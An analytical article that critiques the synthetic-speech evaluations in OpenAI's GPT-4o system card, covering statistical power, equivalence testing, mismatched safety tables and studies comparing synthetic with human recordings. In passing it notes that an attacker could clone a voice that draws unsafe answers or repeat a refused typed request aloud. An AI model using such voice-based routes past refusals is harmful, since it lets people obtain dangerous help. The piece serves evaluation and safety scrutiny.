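OpenAI reported two comparisons that used this synthetic speech. In one, it gave GPT-4o the same questions in preset voices and in cloned voices. In the other, it gave the model typed requests and then the same requests read aloud. The differences were small in both comparisons, but OpenAI published few figures, and the two sets it published for typed and spoken requests don't match.

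### Three preset voices and 27 cloned ones

OpenAI reports that GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the 27 cloned voices than with the three preset ones on TriviaQA, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and the chosen parts of MMLU. OpenAI also used an internal set of conversations to test whether the model complied and refused consistently, and did not find that the model's behaviour varied with the voice.

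OpenAI shows the scores in two bar charts but gives no figures in the text, so the text gives the direction of the difference in ability but not its size. OpenAI's short descriptions of the charts on the web page mention only "similar performance levels" and "consistent ratings". The text also omits the number of questions, the spread of scores between voices and the statistical test behind the word "significantly".

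The "human voices" in OpenAI's charts are clones, so the comparison can't show how GPT-4o's scores differ between synthetic speech and real human speech. If Voice Engine made every speaker unusually easy to understand, scores on both sets of voices would rise, and the gap between them might not change. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have needed human recordings of the same questions, which some other researchers have used.

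Even as a comparison of accents, the experiment doesn't separate accent from other differences between the voices. The preset voices came from professional actors, whose samples were probably cleaner than the other 27. Voice Engine may also have imitated some speakers better than others. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to answer in the preset voices, and that alone might make speech in those voices easier for it to process, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

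GPT-4o's training could also have made the test too easy. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the 27 test voices out of the varied speech it used in training. If the training data included some of them, or a lot of other speech from Voice Engine, GPT-4o might do better on the test than with a caller it had never heard.

An average over 27 voices can also hide a serious problem for a few people. If GPT-4o scored 9 points lower with three of the cloned voices than with the preset voices, and no differently with the other 24, the average gap would be 3 × 9 / 27 = 1 point. That looks marginal, but three of the 27 speakers would get much worse service, and OpenAI ran the experiment because some users might get worse service than others. A separate score for each voice would reveal the problem.

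Even separate scores would be weak evidence about whole accents. The speakers came from "a wide range of countries", so most countries can have had only a few speakers each, and a low score could be due to one person's way of talking. Accents also vary continuously. Wei and colleagues admit that the synthetic accents in their benchmark may not capture this variation, and that limited computing power kept them from making more voices for each condition. OpenAI's 27 samples may not capture it either.

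### How large a gap could have gone unnoticed

"Not significantly worse" means that OpenAI's test could not distinguish the gap from chance. How informative that result is depends on how small a gap the test could detect, which can't be calculated from the text of the system card. The following example is only illustrative.

Suppose GPT-4o's accuracy varies from voice to voice with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which means that a typical voice scores about 2 points above or below the average for its set. This figure is an assumption and not a measurement of GPT-4o. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance from the choice of voices, is then

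2 × √(1/27 + 1/3) ≈ 1.2 points

By the usual convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 2.4 points here. If the true gap between cloned and preset voices were 1 point, OpenAI's test would have had about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant difference. The chance would rise to one in two for a true gap of 2.4 points, and to four in five for a gap of about 3.4 points.

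If GPT-4o gets 10% of questions wrong when they are asked in a preset voice and 12% wrong in a cloned one, the 2-point gap means that the speaker with the cloned voice gets a fifth more wrong answers.

The main limitation in this example is that it has only three preset voices, so one unusually clear voice can shift their average. An unlimited number of cloned voices would reduce the threshold only from 2.4 points to 2.3. Using six preset voices, as many as OpenAI already offered to developers, would reduce it to 1.8.

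The threshold also scales with the assumed standard deviation. It would be 1.2 points if the standard deviation were 1 point, and 4.8 points if it were 4.

OpenAI may have calculated significance by counting answers instead of voices. With 1,000 questions, there would be 3,000 answers to preset voices and 27,000 to cloned ones. If about 80% of the answers were right and each counted as an independent observation, the standard error would be about 0.8 points and the threshold for significance about 1.5. This method seems more sensitive, but it treats 27,000 answers to 27 speakers as if each were to a different speaker. It could show that GPT-4o did worse with these particular voices, but it would be much weaker evidence of how GPT-4o would do with a new user's voice.

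OpenAI writes that the cloned voices did marginally worse "across all four tasks", which probably means that they came out slightly behind on each. This is one hint that the gap was real, but a weak one, because the same 30 voices took part in all four tasks. Three preset voices that happened to be very clear would probably come out ahead every time. Even if the four results were independent, the cloned voices would come out behind on all of them once in 16 times by chance, with no real difference between the groups.

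### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

People often read "no significant difference" as "no difference". Medical statisticians have warned against this for decades, and Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered it a far greater problem than the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to differences that are significant but unimportant. As the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, a non-significant result means only that researchers can't reject the hypothesis of no effect, not that the hypothesis is true.

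Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond "non-significant" results* (2026), recommend a different procedure, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), for showing that two things are practically the same. According to the University of Oxford, psychologists, medical researchers and drug regulators already use it, but it is uncommon in many of the natural sciences.

The researchers first decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose OpenAI had decided that a gap of less than 2 points in either direction was too small to matter. One test would then check whether the data rule out the cloned voices being at least 2 points worse, and a second would check whether they rule out the cloned voices being at least 2 points better. OpenAI could claim practical equivalence only if the data ruled out both. In practice, researchers usually calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the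 true gap, and check that all of it lies between −2 and +2.

In the example with a standard error of 1.2 points, suppose the cloned voices score 1 point worse. The 90% interval is

1 ± 1.645 × 1.2, or roughly −1 to +3 points

This interval includes zero, so the gap isn't significant. But it also includes gaps of more than 2 points, so OpenAI couldn't claim equivalence, and the experiment would be inconclusive. Even if the two sets had scored the same, the interval would extend almost exactly 2 points in each direction, and the claim would narrowly fail. With an observed gap of 1 point, OpenAI would need about 22 voices in each set to establish equivalence.

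OpenAI accurately reports a small disadvantage in ability and adds that the difference wasn't significant. It doesn't mention an equivalence test or say how large a gap it would consider important, and it doesn't claim that GPT-4o understands all accents equally well.

The safety result has the same weakness, and averages are even less suitable there because an attacker can choose a voice, whereas a person with an unfavourable accent can't easily change it. If GPT-4o gave harmful help to just one of the 30 voices, an attacker could imitate that voice with a synthesiser, so the weakest result matters more than the average.

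Finding the voice that most often gets unsafe answers takes many prompts, because unsafe answers are rare. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests in one voice, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it ran in each voice.

### Typed requests and the same requests read aloud

For its other comparison, OpenAI ran its existing safety tests on GPT-4o with the prompts given both as text and as synthetic speech. It measured how often the model avoided giving an unsafe answer and how often it avoided refusing a harmless request. A perfect score on each measure is 1. The two scores need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would get 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

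OpenAI concludes that its safety training in text carried over strongly to speech, but the main table and the appendix in the PDF of the system card give different scores.

| Where the scores appear | Avoids unsafe answers: text | Avoids unsafe answers: speech | Avoids over-refusal: text | Avoids over-refusal: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, main table | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| PDF, appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
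| Web version, main table and appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the PDF's main table, GPT-4o is slightly less safe in speech than in text, giving unsafe answers to 7% of spoken prompts and 5% of typed ones. In the appendix, it is slightly safer in speech, with an unsafe rate close to zero for spoken prompts and about 1% for typed ones. Rounding can't explain the difference between the table and the appendix.

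The discrepancy in the level of safety is more serious than the change in direction. The main table implies an unsafe answer to one spoken prompt in 14, which would be a substantial problem, while the appendix implies fewer than one in 200 (if "1.0" is a score rounded to two decimal places). The over-refusal rates also differ, as GPT-4o refused 18% of harmless spoken requests according to the main table and 9% according to the appendix.

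OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy in any version of the system card. The two tables may describe different checkpoints. In the appendix, OpenAI identifies the models as the GPT-4o model then used for text and the new Voice Mode model, but it labels the main table's columns only "Text" and "Audio". OpenAI kept improving the safeguards during the months of testing, so the lower scores might come from an earlier checkpoint.

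The tables might also cover different prompts. OpenAI refers readers of the main table to the appendix for "further evaluations", which could mean additional tests. But OpenAI describes the method in almost the same words in both places, and the main table in the web version includes the appendix's overall scores.

OpenAI most likely replaced an old table on the web page and forgot to replace it in the PDF. The two versions also differ elsewhere. For example, the number of tasks in a test by the outside organisation METR is 77 on the web page and 86 in the PDF.

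OpenAI had at least one later chance to correct the table, when it posted the system card on a preprint server in October 2024, but that copy still contains both sets of scores. It also describes the result of a programming test slightly differently from the PDF on OpenAI's site, so OpenAI must have edited one of the two without fixing the discrepancy between the scores. OpenAI probably stands by the higher scores. They appear in three of the four tables, but this isn't independent confirmation because OpenAI repeated the same scores.

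### Scores for the most serious requests

In the appendix, OpenAI also gives scores for six kinds of especially harmful request. They show how often each model avoided an unsafe answer.

| Subject of the request | GPT-4o then in use, text | New GPT-4o, text | New GPT-4o, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
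| Extremist propaganda | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The new model was at least as safe in speech as in text on every subject. The largest difference was 3 points, for non-violent wrongdoing. The overall speech score was 1.0, although 2% of the answers about sexual content involving minors were unsafe. The score can still round to 1.0 if such prompts were a small part of the test.

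The reason GPT-4o would be safer in speech is unclear. Spoken answers may be shorter and contain fewer usable details. Voice Engine might have garbled some of the requests. The difference might also be due to chance.

OpenAI's other safeguards may also have helped. OpenAI doesn't say whether its moderation program, which can block a reply, was running during the test. In the PDF, the over-refusal scores have a footnote about conversations that OpenAI's safeguards cut off unnecessarily. This suggests that some safeguards may have been active, though OpenAI uses the same footnote in its discussion of the voice output classifier. If safeguards were active, the speech scores describe the whole product and not just the model.

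### Similar scores can hide different failures

Without the number of prompts, it is also hard to judge whether a 2-point difference is due to chance. For the scores of 0.95 and 0.93 in the PDF's main table, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points with 500 prompts, so the gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 prompts, it would be about 0.75 points, and the gap would be statistically significant. These estimates assume, for simplicity, that the typed and spoken results are independent.

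The text and speech results aren't independent, because OpenAI used the same prompts for both. Comparing them prompt by prompt would be much more informative than comparing overall scores. Suppose GPT-4o answers 50 of 1,000 prompts unsafely in text and 70 in speech. The 70 might include all of the original 50, in which case speech adds 20 failures and removes none. Or there might be no overlap, in which case speech removes 50 failures and adds 70. In both cases, the overall scores are 0.95 for text and 0.93 for speech.

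The share of prompts on which GPT-4o was safe in either text or speech but unsafe in the other could therefore be from 2% to 12%. For over-refusal, with scores of 0.81 and 0.82, the share that differed could be from 1% to 37%. Strong transfer from text to speech should mean that GPT-4o usually makes the same decision about the same request, but similar overall scores don't show that it does. OpenAI could show whether it does by publishing the number of prompts on which the text and speech results differed.

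A developer would want to know whether the failures are the same in text and speech. If they are, better training in text should fix most of them in speech as well. If they are different, the developer has to find the spoken ones separately, and an attacker who meets a refusal in text can try again aloud.

### What the text tests left out

OpenAI limits its claim about transfer to refusals in areas its policies already covered. A text test can't show whether GPT-4o will refuse a request that depends on hearing the speaker, so OpenAI tested some of these requests separately.

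OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, but still to name the person associated with a famous quotation. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused and answered 70% of those it should have answered. The released version correctly refused 98% and correctly answered 83%.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess things that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, and to answer cautiously about things it might reveal, such as accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of audio it used or give separate results for different voices. Accents could easily affect the results, since the questions are about how a person sounds. The 16% of responses that were still wrong might involve some groups of speakers much more often than others.

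For general knowledge, OpenAI compares TriviaQA scores between preset and cloned voices but gives no text score for the same sample of questions. Published text scores can't be used instead because they aren't based on that sample. GPT-4o could have scored several points lower than with text in every voice because it had to listen to the questions, and this experiment wouldn't show it.

OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in its medical testing. It gave GPT-4o 22 medical tests in text, and the model beat its predecessor on 21 of them. On one set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4o scored 89.4%, up from its predecessor's 78.2%. But OpenAI says more work is needed to find out whether the transfer from text to speech that it saw for refusals extends to these tests, so GPT-4o may do less well than its written scores suggest when a patient describes symptoms aloud.

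### Other languages and noisy rooms

The comparison of voices used only English speech, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o works for someone who speaks to it in another language. The same system card reports written tests on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where GPT-4o scored 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili and 65.8% in Yoruba. Someone who asks such questions in Yoruba may therefore be at a 29-point disadvantage even before accent or sound quality has any effect. OpenAI reports no spoken version of this test.

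Both comparisons also appear to have used clean audio, without the noise, echoes and intentional or accidental interruptions that had seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour.

OpenAI gives no failure rates for these anecdotal findings. The problem may have been rare or limited to a few kinds of request, but OpenAI lists it among the weaknesses for which its safeguards were still at an early stage or in development. The high safety scores for speech are therefore best read as applying to good conditions.

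These conditions could also affect the comparison of accents. People can often follow an unfamiliar accent in a quiet room but not in a noisy one, and the same could be true of GPT-4o. An accent that makes almost no difference in a clean clip might then make a large difference in a moving car. To find out, OpenAI would have had to add the same background noise to all 30 voices.

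## How results on synthetic speech compare with results on human recordings

OpenAI compared preset voices with cloned ones, both of which were synthetic. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tested AI systems on both synthetic speech and human recordings. They found no measurable gap between the two on arithmetic problems, but one system made almost six times as many errors transcribing real children's speech as synthetic children's speech.

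None of these researchers tested Voice Engine or Advanced Voice Mode. A few tested models that, like GPT-4o, take in audio and reason about it. Many others tested speech recognisers, which only transcribe, or classifiers that label a speaker's emotion. Speech that a recogniser transcribes poorly may well be hard for GPT-4o too, but GPT-4o doesn't need a perfect transcript to give a good answer, so a recogniser's error rate is only indirect evidence of how well GPT-4o would perform.

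### Arithmetic problems read by three people

The experiment most like OpenAI's tests is in *Hearing is Believing?*, which studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Three people each recorded the same 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, and the researchers compared these recordings with synthetic versions.

GPT-4o-Mini-Audio, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, solved 95 of the 100 problems in synthetic speech, and 95, 95 and 97 with the three human speakers, an average of 95.7%. It was also similarly sycophantic. When the user pushed it towards a wrong answer, it gave up two of its correct answers in synthetic speech, and none, one and two with the human speakers. Qwen2-Audio, a much weaker open model, solved 47% of the problems in synthetic speech and an average of 49% in human speech, and gave up about 70% of its correct answers in both.

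With only 100 problems, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a real gap of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers call for more speakers, accents, microphones and recording conditions.

A more serious problem may be that the models received the questions in writing as well as in audio. The study's prompt template has a place for the written question, and a printed example shows a complete GSM8K problem as text. If this experiment also included the text, the models could have solved the problems without listening, and the scores would have matched regardless of who was speaking. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears.

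### Questions about a spoken passage

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, tested whether models can recognize when a recording doesn't contain the answer to a question. They used synthetic and human versions of 26 passages and asked the same 214 written questions about both. The passages contained the answers to 88 of the questions but not to the other 126.

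The researchers tested two systems. The first, Qwen2-Audio, takes in audio directly, as GPT-4o does, but replies in text. The second worked like ChatGPT's old Voice Mode, without the spoken reply. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the passage, and a text model answered from the transcript. Each system ran once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer.

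| System and prompt | Invented an answer: synthetic | Invented an answer: human | Answered correctly: synthetic | Answered correctly: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.1% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, told to abstain | 78.6% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Chain, plain | 64.3% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 71.6% |
| Chain, told to abstain | 11.1% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 71.6% |

The chain did far better on synthetic speech than on human speech. With the instruction to abstain, it invented answers to 11% of the unanswerable questions when the passages were read by synthetic voices, and to 66% of the same questions when they were read by people. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the difference to Whisper's transcripts, which had more mistakes when the readers were human, especially in names. For example, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario". A text model can probably tell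 when a fact is missing from a clean transcript, but in a garbled one it is harder to tell whether the fact is missing or was misheard.

Results on synthetic speech had already misled the researchers once. In an earlier test that used only synthetic speech, the chain invented answers to 2.5% of unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 17.5%. The audio evidently contained enough information for the chain to abstain, so Qwen2-Audio's errors seemed to come from its reasoning rather than its speech recognition. The chain's advantage disappeared on a larger set of human recordings with different questions, where the rates were 67.7% for the chain and 69.8% for Qwen2-Audio.

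Qwen2-Audio is the better guide to GPT-4o because, like GPT-4o, it has no separate transcription step. It invented answers about as often with human speech as with synthetic speech, and the 6-point difference when it was instructed to abstain could be due to chance. However, its share of correct answers was lower when a human read the passage, by 9 points with the plain prompt and 8 with the instruction. If GPT-4o behaves the same way, OpenAI's knowledge scores are somewhat too high for real callers, but its tests of whether the model answers at all are more reliable.

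The comparison covers only one fairly weak model and one synthesiser, which limits what can be inferred from it. Qwen2-Audio was also already so poor at abstaining that human speech could hardly have made it worse. Its results depended much more on the questions than on the speaker. When the researchers replaced model-generated questions with ones that people had written to look answerable, its rate of invented answers rose by 61 points, though the passages and their length also changed.

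*VoxMind* (2026), a paper on a spoken assistant that can use software tools, includes a comparison closer to everyday use. People recorded 150 requests, and a synthesiser read the same text. On two measures of success, the assistant scored 93.3% and 67.3% with synthetic speech, and 86.0% and 60.7% with human speech. In 60 of the human recordings, the speakers deliberately stuttered or hesitated, or spoke in a noisy place. The gap on the first measure amounts to 11 requests. If all 11 came from those 60 recordings, the assistant did 18 percentage points worse on them and no worse on ordinary speech, but the overall scores don't show whether they did.

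### Children, accents and ordinary conversation

Transcription tests show much larger gaps. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of real children with synthetic imitations of children saying the same words. Whisper's word error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real ones. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children. The real speech was not especially hard for people. Human listeners averaged a 4.7% error rate on samples from the whole benchmark, which also includes noisy and accented recordings.

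In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with cloned voices. They cloned each child's voice from a clip of about four seconds. A small version of Whisper had error rates of 7.7% and 8.2% on two sets of cloned speech, and 19.8% and 22.2% on real speech from the two collections that the clones came from. The cloned and real speech used different sentences, and the researchers had removed words such as "um" from the synthesiser's text, so some of the gap comes from what was said rather than how the voices sounded.

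Goodarzi and colleagues also trained the recogniser on cloned speech from the first collection. Its error rate on new cloned clips fell from 7.7% to 2.1%, a reduction of almost three quarters. On recordings of real children, it fell from 19.8% to 16.4%, a reduction of about a sixth. Testing only with synthetic speech would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement. GPT-4o's scores could be inflated in the same way if its training audio included speech from Voice Engine.

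Synthetic speech can be harder to recognise than human recordings. In *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results* (2022), a recogniser had an error rate of 25.6% on synthetic children's speech and 15.3% on real children's speech, probably because the synthesisers of the time were worse. Which kind of speech is harder depends on both the synthesiser and the people it imitates.

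Accents are more relevant to GPT-4o's tests than children's speech, because OpenAI chose its 27 voice samples to represent many countries. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) reports that Whisper's error rate was 17.1% on synthetic Nigerian-accented English and 28.9% on recordings of real Nigerian speakers. The texts were different, so the voices may not explain the whole gap. Kukanov and Chai found a difference in the same direction for Chatterbox's clones of Singapore English speakers, but not for CosyVoice 3's.

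Error rates also vary so much between accents that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. In the tests by Tay and colleagues, the same version of Whisper had an error rate of 4.1% on recordings of people speaking English with various foreign accents. This was about a seventh of its rate on the Nigerian recordings, though the recording conditions and sentences probably differed too.

Conversation is harder for a synthetic voice to imitate than an accent is. Tay and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers on English and found an average error rate of 4.1% when people read sentences aloud and 19.9% when they talked freely. On utterances of fewer than six words, such as "stop" or "next", the lowest error rate was 38.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe.

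Poor sound can also raise error rates more on free conversation than on read sentences. When Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of speech, the average error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on read sentences and from 19.9% to 87.6% on conversation, partly because some recognisers produced words nobody had said. A developer who adds noise to synthetic clips of written sentences is therefore testing the easier case.

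These numbers apply to recognisers, and Tay and colleagues point out that speech-to-speech systems can often converse fluently even when a transcript of the conversation contains errors. Ordinary conversation may therefore reduce the performance of a model like GPT-4o much less than that of a recogniser.

Developers can also make synthetic speakers hesitate, interrupt and show emotion, as researchers did with the simulated callers in *SpokenUS* (2026). Human listeners rated these callers almost as natural as human recordings, and found their behaviour more convincing than that of the same synthetic voice without the additions. This improves on Voice Engine reading out a written benchmark, but the listeners' ratings do not show whether a model would respond to the callers as it does to humans.

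### Tone of voice

Some of the largest differences between results on synthetic and human speech involve emotion. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, transcribed human recordings of acted emotions and had synthesisers speak the same words with the same emotions. Human annotators removed any synthetic clips in which the emotion wasn't clear. The researchers then trained an emotion classifier on one kind of speech and tested it on both.

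| Training speech | TESS: human | TESS: synthetic | IEMOCAP: human | IEMOCAP: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.6% | 15.3% | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| Synthetic | 15.0% | 91.8% | 55.7% | 89.2% |

TESS and IEMOCAP are two collections of emotional speech. TESS has seven emotions, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. A classifier trained on human recordings was almost perfect on human speech but barely better than guessing on synthetic speech, and the reverse was true of a classifier trained on synthetic speech. Each had apparently learned features that happened to go with an emotion in its own kind of audio but were missing or different in the other kind.

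General speech models rely mostly on the words to identify emotion. Ge and colleagues tested GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni. On two collections where the words usually reveal the emotion, average accuracy was 73.3%. It fell to 19.6% on TESS and a similar collection, where actors speak the same sentences in different emotions and only the tone distinguishes them. Prompting the models to pay attention to the tone didn't help.

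Ge and colleagues write that a significant gap between human and synthetic speech remains even for leading models, but their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro don't fit that claim well. It scored 22.1% on the human recordings in TESS and 26.5% on the synthetic ones, and it also did slightly better with synthetic speech on IEMOCAP. The collapse in performance from one kind of speech to the other occurred in specialised classifiers, while general models already scored so low on TESS that they had little room to fall.

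If GPT-4o mostly ignores tone, a synthesiser that gets the tone wrong will rarely change the model's answer to a trivia question, which is mildly reassuring for OpenAI's tests of knowledge and refusals. Synthetic speech would be a much riskier substitute for human recordings in a test of how the model responds to a caller who sounds frightened, because that test depends on tone.

People can't reliably judge by ear whether synthetic speech is a good substitute for human recordings. In a listening experiment reported in *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), people judged clones from two commercial systems to be human 70% and 71% of the time, about as often as real recordings (71%). The best openly available system reached 50%. Yet in the experiments of Ge and colleagues, a simple test on the classifier's internal representation of the audio separated human from synthetic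 speech with 99.8% accuracy. The two studies used different synthesisers, but a voice could evidently convince a listener and still be an unusual input for a model.

Even the commercial systems' success depends on how researchers ask the question. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports that when listeners compared synthetic voices directly with voice actors, they chose the synthetic voice as more human-like only 19% of the time on average. The actors scored lower than every synthesiser on three automatic quality measures, so a developer can't use those measures to check realism.

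### Does cloning the speaker close the gap?

OpenAI's use of 27 cloned voices assumes that a clone is a better stand-in for a person than a preset voice. Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Synthetic Twins*. They took 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences and made several synthetic copies of each, adding one feature of the original at a time.

The copies, all of the same sentence, were:

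- a stock voice that came with the synthesiser
- the stock voice closest in pitch to the real speaker
- a clone of the speaker, made from a different recording
- the clone with the sound of the original recording, including its background noise, loudness and compression, which the researchers call the channel
- the same again at the original speaking rate

The researchers also applied the original recording channel to the stock voice, to separate the effect of the recording from that of the speaker. They transcribed everything with six speech recognisers and repeated the main comparisons with 19.

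A synthetic copy can resemble the original in at least two ways that matter for testing: its overall error rate and which sentences are hard. Tuncer and colleagues measured agreement on hard sentences with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sentences have the same order of difficulty in both versions and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

They also calculated how many real recordings a synthetic set is worth. Let W be a recogniser's error rate on all 743 real recordings in the larger sample from which they selected the 507. Let W(S) be its rate on the synthetic set, and Ŵ(n) its rate on n real recordings chosen at random. The worth of the synthetic set, averaged over the recognisers, is the n for which

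E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

E is the average over many random choices. If a synthetic set is equivalent to nine real recordings, its error rate is as far from the true rate as the error rate on nine random real recordings would typically be. This sampling error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings, so the error rate from a set equivalent to 100 recordings is about half as far from the true rate as that from a set equivalent to 25.

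The results below are for two synthesisers, XTTS and Chatterbox. A negative error gap means the synthetic speech was easier than the real speech.

| Version | XTTS: error gap (points) | XTTS: agreement | XTTS: worth | Chatterbox: agreement | Chatterbox: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | −5.7 | 0.38 | 9 | 0.41 | 56 |
| Stock voice, matched pitch | −7.9 | 0.38 | 5 | not tested | not tested |
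| Stock voice and channel | −1.8 | 0.35 | 45 | 0.35 | 26 |
| Clone | +0.5 | 0.44 | 32 | 0.55 | 21 |
| Clone and channel | +5.2 | 0.44 | 19 | 0.50 | 122 |
| Clone, channel and rate | +13.5 | 0.41 | 3 | not tested | not tested |
| The same real recordings | 0 | 1 | 251 | 1 | 251 |

Even the 507 human recordings provide only as much information as 251 randomly chosen ones would, because the researchers had to choose speakers with a second recording to clone from.

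Matching the pitch made XTTS's speech even easier. Matching the speaking rate made it much harder, but the researchers suspect that XTTS's speed control spoiled the speech, so this step is weak evidence about timing.

Cloning made the copies behave more like the originals, sentence by sentence. Agreement between them rose from 0.41 to 0.55 with Chatterbox and from 0.50 to 0.62 with a third synthesiser, VoxCPM2. The gain with XTTS was smaller and could have been due to chance when six recognisers transcribed the speech. The synthesisers that imitated voices most closely also had the highest agreement, so some of what makes a sentence hard to transcribe seems to come from the speaker's voice, and a good clone preserves it.

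For estimating the overall error rate, cloning with Chatterbox made the set less useful, reducing its value from the equivalent of 56 recordings to 21, even though agreement improved. VoxCPM2 made the closest clones, but they were so easy to understand that the error rate was 10 points too low, and the set was only as useful as three recordings. Synthetic speech can therefore reproduce which of a speaker's sentences are hard to understand while making them much easier than they are in the speaker's own recordings.

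Adding the channel mainly changed the overall error rate, which helped when the synthetic speech was too easy and hurt when it was already hard enough. Chatterbox's clones were too easy, and with the channel added they became the best set in the experiment, worth 122 recordings. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 49 to 239, and with 19 recognisers the same set was worth 70. XTTS's clones were already about as hard as the originals on average, and the channel made them too hard. Tuncer and colleagues explain that a clone keeps some of the sound of the clip it was made from, so adding the channel can apply the same noise twice.

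The researchers repeated the Chatterbox experiment with 507 recordings from another collection, VoxForge, where they knew who the speakers were without matching them by software. Cloning raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.50 and made the set worth 52 recordings instead of 8. Here the stock voice had been harder than real speech.

Cloning closes part of the gap, and some of the rest is due to chance in the synthesis. When XTTS cloned the same recordings twice, the two results agreed only at 0.69. The remaining differences were spread over many sentences and were almost unrelated to background noise, pauses or speaking rate. The researchers think they may come from how someone says a particular sentence, such as where the emphasis falls. A 15-second sample can't contain that information for a sentence the person has never read.

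Tuncer and colleagues tested only Turkish speech recognisers on read sentences, so their numbers don't apply to GPT-4o, but two of their findings probably do in general terms. First, adding more clips doesn't fix a synthetic set that is too easy, because all the clips share the same bias. Even 30,000 of them could be no more useful than a few dozen real recordings for estimating how often a model fails. Second, cloned voices inherited the sound of their samples. If Voice Engine's clones did too, OpenAI's accent test compared microphones and rooms as well as accents.

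Synthetic speech did better at ranking systems. Every Chatterbox version of the original 507 recordings ranked the six recognisers correctly, and the ranking of 19 recognisers was nearly correct. OpenAI could therefore reasonably use synthetic prompts to check whether a new version of GPT-4o was clearly better or worse than the last one. However, Tuncer and colleagues warn against using synthetic speech to separate systems that perform similarly.

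To test question-answering models, Wei and colleagues cloned the voices of three people with American, British and Indian accents and had the clones read all 400 questions. The models showed much the same biases as they did with stock voices. This fits OpenAI's finding for GPT-4o, but Wei and colleagues had no human recordings of the questions either.

### Why the gap is small in some tests and large in others

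How closely results on synthetic speech match results on human recordings depends mostly on how similar the two kinds of speech are. Modern synthesisers produce speech that is almost the same as that of adults reading ordinary sentences into a good microphone, and speech recognisers make about as many errors on the synthetic speech as on the recordings. Synthesisers don't reproduce some features of a hesitant eight-year-old's speech.

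The effect of a misheard word depends on the task. Suppose that a question contains k essential words, and that a model mishears each of them with probability w. If the mistakes are independent, the share of questions with at least one essential word wrong is

1 − (1 − w)^k

If each question has four essential words, at least one would be misrecognized in about 7% of questions at the error rates from the F5-TTS experiment, which were 1.87% for human speech and 1.89% for synthetic speech. The share would be 28% at an error rate of 8%, roughly the rate for cloned children's voices, and 59% at 20%, roughly the rate for real children's voices. A good language model can correct many of these mistakes from context, so the real effect would be smaller.

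Misheard names are especially hard to correct from context. A model can often guess a misheard verb in an arithmetic problem, but if it hears "Ontario" instead of "Monterey", the question still makes sense and is about the wrong place. In the recordings of Nigerian speakers, Whisper got at least one name wrong in 52% of the utterances that contained names. Of OpenAI's benchmarks, TriviaQA is probably the most vulnerable to such errors, because so many trivia questions depend on a name. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, should be much less affected.

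The gap between synthetic and human speech also depends on the system's design. The text model in a chain can't recover a sound the recogniser got wrong, whereas a single model such as GPT-4o can, in principle, use the rest of the sentence to choose between possible words. That may be why Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell by 9 points on human speech and the chain's by 23 when both had the plain prompt. Results from recognisers and chains therefore probably exaggerate the gap for GPT-4o, by an unknown amount.

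### The missing comparison of refusals

No published study seems to compare how often a voice model refuses the same harmful requests in human recordings and in synthetic speech. This is the comparison that matters most for OpenAI's safety scores.

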